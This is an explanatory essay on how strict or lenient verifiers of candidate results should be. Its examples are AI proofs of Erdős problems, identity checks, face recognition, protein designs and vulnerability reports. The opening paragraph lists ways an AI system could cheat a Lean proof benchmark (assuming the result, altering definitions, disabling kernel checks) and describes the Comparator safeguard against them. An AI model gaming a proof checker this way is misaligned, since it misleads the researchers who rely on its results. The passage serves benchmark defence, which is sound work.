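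*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how to prevent AI systems from cheating when they submit proofs. The benchmark asks them to settle 68 conjectures in Lean, all open in August 2026 and most due to Paul Erdős. A system could try to cheat by assuming the result, changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switching off the checks made by Lean's kernel. A program called Comparator compares the submitted statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard assumptions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs.

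Lean's drawback is that it cannot accept a correct proof written in ordinary mathematical language. Someone has to formalize the proof first, which may take longer than finding the argument. If the proof relies on well-known theorems that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's library of formalized mathematics, the author must prove those too. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other AI systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that such scores may substantially understate mathematical ability, because a system could find a correct argument but fail to formalize it.

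In pure mathematics this strictness does little harm. Lean reports which step failed, and the author can repair it and try again as often as necessary. Meanwhile, mathematicians can still read the informal argument. A journal that accepted only formal proofs, however, would turn away a great deal of correct work.

Because Lean certifies only the formal statement, people still have to read that statement and the definitions it uses. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is the conjecture that all points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros, have a real part of 1/2. Where the real part is greater than 1, the function equals a simple infinite series and is never zero. A formal statement that covered only this region would be true because there are no zeros there. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, but that proof would not establish the Riemann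 hypothesis.

Such mismatches are common. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some statements were vacuously true, which inflated scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them. They also cite a system that automatically translates answers into formal language and then proves them. Its acceptance precision was 84.5%, far below what Lean's reliability would suggest.

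Sometimes the original problem is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI system's work on an Erdős problem that used the word "density". The system proved the claim for one meaning and disproved it for another, and a third version is still open. Lean can certify both the proof and the disproof but cannot determine which meaning Erdős intended. Bloom therefore compared each statement that his and Adamczewski's own software had translated with the original problem.

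### When a rejection does serious harm

Strict verification is safe only if a fallback can reach the right answer after a correct output is rejected, and before the delay causes harm.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states quickly adopted an identity check from the company ID.me for unemployment benefits. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the states offered no meaningful alternative, and people whose automated check failed had to wait in online queues for hours to reach a trusted referee. This fallback could not handle the number of people who needed it.

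In the earlier example, 109,000 of a million genuine applicants failed the first automated check. If none of them succeeded on a retry and each needed 20 minutes with a referee, 200 referees working six hours a day would take about 30 working days to clear the queue. Real failure rates may be much higher. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that the Department of Homeland Security tested more than 3,000 combinations of systems, and only 5% verified at least 90% of legitimate users.

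Suppose that accepting an impostor costs the state $5,000. If a genuine applicant can see a referee the same day, a false rejection might cost $20 in lost time, and the state should accept an application only if it is at least 99.6% likely to be genuine. If the applicant has to wait six weeks without income and falls behind on rent, a false rejection might do $1,000 of harm, and the threshold falls to 83%. If the state chose the first threshold and then let the queue grow, its system would be much stricter than the costs justify.

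The state can keep the strict threshold and reduce the harm from each false rejection by hiring more referees. It could also pay applicants for the first week or two while a referee reviews their case. An impostor would then receive a small part of the $5,000, and a genuine applicant would have some income during the wait. This works only if the state can stop payments quickly once it discovers a fraud.

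Which error is worse can change from one use to another. When police use face recognition, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The Federation of American Scientists describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy photo of a partly hidden face, and counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026. If the software finds no match, detectives can still look for other evidence, so police should demand very strong evidence that a match is right before making an arrest.

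Searching for missing children is just as serious, but here rejecting a true match does more harm than accepting a false one. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. If the software rejects a true match, police may have no other lead, and the child stays missing. If it accepts a false match, an officer may spend a few hours ruling it out. Suppose a check takes two hours and finding a child is worth at least 2,000 hours of police time. Officers should then investigate any match with more than a 0.1% chance of being right.

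Default settings can hide this difference. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face-recognition service at its default cutoff of 80%, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to photos of people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that this cutoff was suitable for finding celebrities on social media and that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. A police force that kept the default would have been using a cutoff meant for a task where mistakes hardly matter.

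A lenient threshold in the search for missing children is safe only if police treat a match as a lead and check it properly. Asking an officer to compare the two photos may not be enough, because the software is often better at this than people and tends to fail on the hardest pairs. Family records or a DNA test would be a much better check, because they provide evidence the software did not have.

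## Exploratory research, where a missed discovery may cost more than a wasted check

In exploratory research, a candidate may be an attempted proof, a protein design or a suspected software vulnerability. Accepting it usually means only that someone will look into it further. If it turns out to be wrong, that check is wasted, but rejecting a good candidate can mean losing a discovery that nobody will look for again.

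### When a candidate is worth checking

Suppose that a correct candidate is worth *V*, that a check costs *c*, and that the check always gives the right answer. Checking a candidate that has a probability *p* of being correct gains p × V on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > c / V

If *V* is 10,000 and *c* is 200, researchers should follow up any candidate with more than a 2% chance of being correct. At exactly 2%, they would break even, because each discovery would take 50 checks on average, at a total cost of 10,000.

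The general threshold formula gives the same answer. A false acceptance costs the 200 spent on the check. A false rejection costs 9,800, the value of the discovery minus the cost of the check that would have confirmed it.

A quick preliminary check can make it worthwhile to pursue candidates that are even less likely to be correct. Suppose a colleague can skim a candidate at a cost of 20, rejecting 90% of the wrong candidates but also 5% of the correct ones. If only the survivors get the full check, the break-even probability falls from 2% to about 0.4%. But a candidate with a better than 24% chance of being correct should go straight to the full check, because the risk of rejecting a correct one outweighs the saving.

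Researchers can easily misjudge both *V* and *c*. If another group would find the same result a year later, *V* is only the value of having it a year sooner. *c* includes everything needed to reach a firm verdict, which may be much more than checking that an argument is valid.

### When there is time for only K checks

Suppose a verifier has sorted 1,000 candidates into four groups, and that *V* and *c* are still 10,000 and 200.

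| Chance of being correct | Candidates | Correct candidates expected |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 6 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 |
| 3% | 300 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 3 |

With unlimited time, the researchers should check the top three groups. Those 400 checks would find 23 of the 26 correct candidates, for a net gain of 150,000. If they have time for only 100 checks, they should rank the candidates and check the top 100, which would find 14 correct candidates for a net gain of 120,000. Checking a random 100 of the 400 would find about 6.

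The limit on checks has in effect raised the threshold from 2% to somewhere between 3% and 10%. The next candidate in line has a 3% chance of being correct, so checking it would gain 300 on average and cost 200. The team should be willing to pay up to 100 more than usual for that additional check.

Ranking works even with uncalibrated scores, but a team with spare capacity should still stop checking when the chance of success falls below c/V.

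If some discoveries are worth more than others, the team should rank candidates by p × V, the chance of a discovery times its value. A 5% chance of a result worth 100,000 ranks ahead of a 40% chance of one worth 10,000. If the team has a fixed number of hours and some checks take longer than others, it should divide p × V by the hours each check takes. If the first candidate takes ten hours to check and the second takes one, the second should go first.

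Checking the top *K* candidates can be the wrong choice when a single success is enough. Suppose the two best candidates each have a 30% chance of success but rely on the same idea, so they succeed or fail together. Checking both gives a 30% chance of at least one success. Replacing one with an unrelated candidate that has a 20% chance raises this to 44%.

### The Gemini study of 700 Erdős problems

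Bloom, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, runs a website that catalogues the problems Paul Erdős posed. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind tried all 700 that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The team used Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, which includes a verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary language. The team could not have read answers to all 700 problems, so it used the verifier to choose which to read.

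| Stage | Number | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers the verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 | |
| Answers people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and about the problem Erdős intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the final 13 solutions, four were seemingly new. Two of these solved the whole problem, and two solved one part. The other nine were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of them there and apparently rediscovered the other four. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) repeats an earlier count of five new and eight known.

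The verifier's acceptance precision was therefore 31.5% or 6.5%, depending on what counts as correct. Both are well above the 2% threshold in the example. But the value of each solution was low. In the experts' judgment, none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of student exercises. If the 212 answers took an average of two hours of expert time each, that would be about 33 hours for each of the 13 and 106 hours for each new solution, which would be worthwhile for an important theorem but not for an exercise.

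Finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question took longer than checking the mathematics. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, and every reduction in that count since then came from discoveries about the literature, not from mathematical errors. One problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

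A stricter verifier would not have removed the 50 technically correct answers to misread problems, because their proofs were valid. Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted definition, and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses. Supplying those definitions would probably have saved expert time without increasing false rejections.

### What AI has solved since

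Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. AI has since solved much harder ones. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that all ten advances came with Lean certificates.

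For their benchmark that August, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many from a large release by OpenAI.

At $300 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate, a solution cost roughly $10,000. By the follow-up rule, further attempts at the same success rate are worthwhile if a solution is worth more than $10,000. But the success rate fell as the easier problems ran out. Less systematic attempts with the same model, many of them with larger budgets, brought the total spending to more than $220,000 and the number of solved conjectures to five. The additional spending came to about $67,000 for each of the three new solutions, although some of it went to solving the first two again.

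Lean let researchers run hundreds of attempts without anyone having to read the failures. When the check is automatic and nearly perfect, the generator can try as many unlikely approaches as the computing budget allows. People still have to understand the proofs that pass, and Adamczewski and Bloom say this work has only begun.

### Protein designs and the laboratory test

Biologists often look for proteins that bind to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. A computer model cannot confirm that a design will bind, but a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it binds. Anthropic, which develops Claude, estimates that 10% to 15% of designs typically bind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

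A filter whose choices were right only 10% of the time would be useless for approving medicines, but it would be worth using to choose which protein designs to test whenever a design that binds is worth more than ten times the cost of a test. If the designs succeeded independently, a batch of 30 chosen by the filter would have a 96% chance of containing at least one that binds.

In practice, designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and another model, Mythos Preview, delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories tested them, and 354 of 1,320 bound, or 27%. Yet no design bound for one of the 15 targets with usable results. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, the chance that all 30 in a batch would fail is less than one in 10,000. After many failures on a target, further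 designs for it are therefore less likely to bind than the average design.

The experiment also measured the benefit of ranking. Among the designs that the models ranked first, 49% bound. With only about 44 such designs, the true share could plausibly be from 35% to 63%, but even 35% is better than the average for all designs. A laboratory that could test only 44 proteins would expect about 22 to bind if it tested the models' first choices, and about 12 if it chose at random.

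### When a verifier would miss the discovery

Epoch AI also runs a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Each problem has its own program to check proposed solutions, even though nobody knows a solution when the problem is added. According to the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch removed two problems on 31 July 2026 because their checking programs would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singularities, which are points where the surface is not smooth. The other was to find an algorithm to decide whether a knot can be undone by letting it pass through itself once.

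Epoch had noticed part of this issue a month earlier, when it changed the prompt for the surface problem because the verifier could not yet handle one of the methods the prompt described. A system that used this method could have solved the problem and still been marked wrong every time, and neither more attempts nor a different threshold would have helped.

On an ordinary benchmark, a mistake like this lowers a score, and someone can find it by comparing the rejected answer with the reference answer. An open problem has no reference answer, so a rejected discovery looks just like another failed attempt. There may also be no solution to find. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the benchmark's estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. In September, Epoch removed another problem because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the verifier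 existed.

The Erdős study has a similar gap. The team did not grade Aletheia's output on the 488 problems where it produced no answer that passed, so the verifier's false rejection rate is unknown. Feng and colleagues list eight Erdős problems that AI systems had fully solved by themselves by the time of writing. Aletheia's sweep solved two, and other groups solved the other six after the team's first evaluations. Aletheia had presumably tried those six too. It may have failed to find a solution, or its verifier may have rejected a correct one.

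The team would have learned fairly little from a small audit. If experts had read the attempts on 59 of those 488 problems, chosen at random, and found nothing correct, the true share of correct answers could still have been as high as 5%. That would be about 24 missed solutions, more than the 13 the study found. Reading the highest-scoring rejected attempts would be a better way to look for missed discoveries, though a random sample is better for estimating their number.

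### The case against a lenient screen

The follow-up rule assumes that a check soon gives a definite answer. Research proofs often need weeks of expert attention, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says their correctness is hard to establish without it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions in the second round of First Proof, with two or three referees for each. If a lenient verifier passes 400 candidates, a group that can check five a week will need 80 weeks to check them all.

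Delay reduces the value of a discovery. While the Erdős team was checking its results before publication, other people independently found five of the 13. When a backlog is likely, the group should use a lower *V* for candidates at the back of the queue, which raises the threshold for adding them.

The rule also assumes that the check catches every wrong candidate. Suppose instead that it accepts 5% of wrong candidates and rejects 5% of correct ones, and that a wrong result does 50,000 of harm once other researchers rely on it. The follow-up threshold then rises from 2% to 22.5%, by the earlier formula for an imperfect second check. A screen that relies on a later check may therefore be far too lenient if that check is only fairly good.

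Errors are especially likely to spread in mathematics, because one proof can depend on many others. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that one of the most important, a 62-page proof about equations with rational solutions, relied on two other results from the same release that were still unconfirmed four days later. If each of the three arguments had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be only 86%.

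A wrong verdict about an open problem can also stop people from working on it. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) describes an automated catalogue that links research papers to open problems in database research and AI. None of the 34 "refutes" verdicts in the database catalogue identified a paper that had disproved an open problem. If researchers had taken these verdicts as final, they might have abandoned 34 open questions. The paper recommends that a status assigned by AI stay "proposed" until someone has checked it.

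### When other people pay for the checks

Suppose someone uses an AI model to look for vulnerabilities in free software and sends the results to the volunteers who maintain it. Sending a report costs the sender $1 of effort, and a genuine vulnerability would bring a $500 reward, so the sender gains from any report with more than a 0.2% chance of being right. The maintainers also spend three hours, worth $300, investigating each report. If finding a genuine vulnerability is worth $5,000 in total to the software's users, then counting everyone's costs, a report is worth sending only if its chance of being right is above $301/$5,000, or about 6%.

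At a 1% success rate, 100 reports would take $30,000 of the maintainers' time and yield one vulnerability worth $5,000, yet the sender would make a profit. A lenient setting may look efficient to the person who chose it only because other people do the checking. The maintainers may also stop reading reports carefully, as some developers do with noisy code reviewers, and then miss the valid ones.

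OpenAI's October release raised the same question on a much larger scale. Leech and colleagues report that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. If each of the roughly 216 others received two or three referees, as in First Proof, mathematicians would have to write between 430 and 650 reports, many of them on longer and more difficult papers. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

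Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues call repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Seventeen problems among 372 results is few, but nobody could have read most of the papers closely in four days, so there may be more. The results were far more valuable than Aletheia's, so even a great deal of checking could be worthwhile for mathematics as a whole, though that leaves open who should do the work.

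OpenAI took on some of the burden. It promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI, and its Lean proofs save readers a great deal of work. One of the released papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a result which the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded in November. The theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Mathlib. A reader who trusts Lean can check those nine lines instead of the 199 pages.

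Feng and colleagues make the related point that people who claim AI speeds up science usually count AI's quick results but leave out the time spent checking wrong answers, fixing subtle errors and searching the literature for earlier solutions. A team deciding how lenient to make its verifier should include those hours even when someone else spends them.

Senders can reduce the burden by doing more of the checking themselves. Someone who reports a vulnerability could include a short program that demonstrates it, and someone who submits a proof could formalize the step most likely to be wrong. The recipient could also limit each sender to a few reports a month, which would force the sender to submit only the best candidates.

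### Tightening the setting before publication

The threshold for a candidate should rise as more people come to rely on it. The table applies the general threshold formula, with made-up costs, to three decisions about the same result.

| Decision | Cost of a false acceptance | Cost of a false rejection | Accept when the chance of being correct exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it a full check | 200, for a wasted check | 9,800, for a lost discovery | 2% |
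| Ask an outside expert to read it | 1,000, for the expert's time | 1,000, for a delay | 50% |
| Publish it as established | 50,000, because other people build on it | 500, for another round of checks | 99% |

The threshold rises at later stages because a mistaken acceptance does more harm then and a rejection does less, since the researchers already know about the candidate and can keep working on it.

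To raise the probability that a candidate is correct from 30% to 99%, the researchers need new evidence from a different kind of check, because the wrong candidates that remain have already passed the first verifier. Raising the threshold does not make a candidate more likely to be correct.

The Erdős team worked in roughly this way. After the verifier passed 212 answers, mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas quickly cut the list to 27. Specialists then examined those 27 carefully, and the team sent the surviving solutions to outside experts before publishing. Feng and colleagues accepted that the quick first pass might be noisier. It may have dropped some correct answers, but it left the specialists with a list in which about half the answers proved meaningful.

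Experts can disagree about whether a proof is correct even at the last stage of checking. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to one of the new problems. Four called it correct, and the fifth objected that it relied on a "standard" theorem without enough justification. They never agreed, so the paper uses a different version of the proof.

When a program accepts an AI solution to one of the open problems, Epoch AI records this on the problem's own page, but it raises the total on its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). HorizonMath, a similar benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, accepts a formula if it matches a known number to high precision, but its guidance is to treat such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) likewise treats the papers it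 collects as claims to have solved open problems, because some may contain errors or repeat earlier work.

Labels like these let researchers share promising candidates early without asking others to rely on them. They work only if the label stays with the result, because a conjecture cited without its label has skipped the last stage.

### Limiting the share of errors in a published list

A research group that publishes many results at once may care less about any single error than about the share of the results that are wrong. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of this share, which equals 1 minus the acceptance precision. If the list of results is empty, the share counts as zero.

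A cap on the false acceptance rate does not limit the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. If 180 of 200 candidates are wrong, a verifier that accepts 5% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones will accept 9 wrong candidates and 18 correct ones, so one-third of the accepted candidates are wrong.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, starts with a *p-value* for each candidate. This is the chance that a wrong candidate would score at least as high. A team can estimate it by comparing the candidate's score with the scores of outputs already known to be wrong. With *m* candidates and a target rate of *q*, the method has three steps:

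1. Sort the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is no greater than k × q / m.
3. Accept the first *k* candidates.

With 200 candidates and a 10% target, the limit is 0.0005 for the first candidate, 0.001 for the second and 0.01 for the twentieth. If the twentieth p-value is 0.009 and every later one is above its limit, the team accepts the first 20 candidates. Even if all 200 were wrong, the team would expect only about 1.8 p-values that small (200 × 0.009), which is 9% of the 20 accepted.

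The method adapts to the number of good candidates. If many have very small p-values, the cutoff becomes more lenient because a few errors are acceptable in a longer list. If almost none do, the cutoff becomes stricter, and the list may be empty. The method needs enough known wrong outputs. With only 99, the smallest p-value the team can safely assign is 1%, so any list in the example that wasn't empty would have at least 20 candidates, however strong the best ones were.

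A team with calibrated probabilities can use a simpler rule and add candidates to the list, most likely first, as long as the average chance of being wrong stays within the target. If the top five have a 99%, 97%, 92%, 85% and 70% chance of being right, a 10% target allows the first four, whose average chance of being wrong is 6.75%. The fourth still has a 15% chance of being wrong, so a reader who plans to use only that result needs its individual probability, not the average.

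The right balance between precision and recall depends on the stage of research. In the Erdős study, 93.5% of the 200 graded answers were wrong or beside the point, but the list was still useful for guiding experts' reading. In a list of established theorems, even a 5% error rate would cause trouble for anyone who combined several of the theorems.

The guarantee is an average over many lists, so any one list may contain a larger share of errors. It also depends on the known wrong outputs resembling the wrong candidates. It covers the whole list, not a selection someone later makes from it. If 2 of 20 published results are wrong and both are among the five most surprising, 40% of the results in a news article about those five will be wrong.
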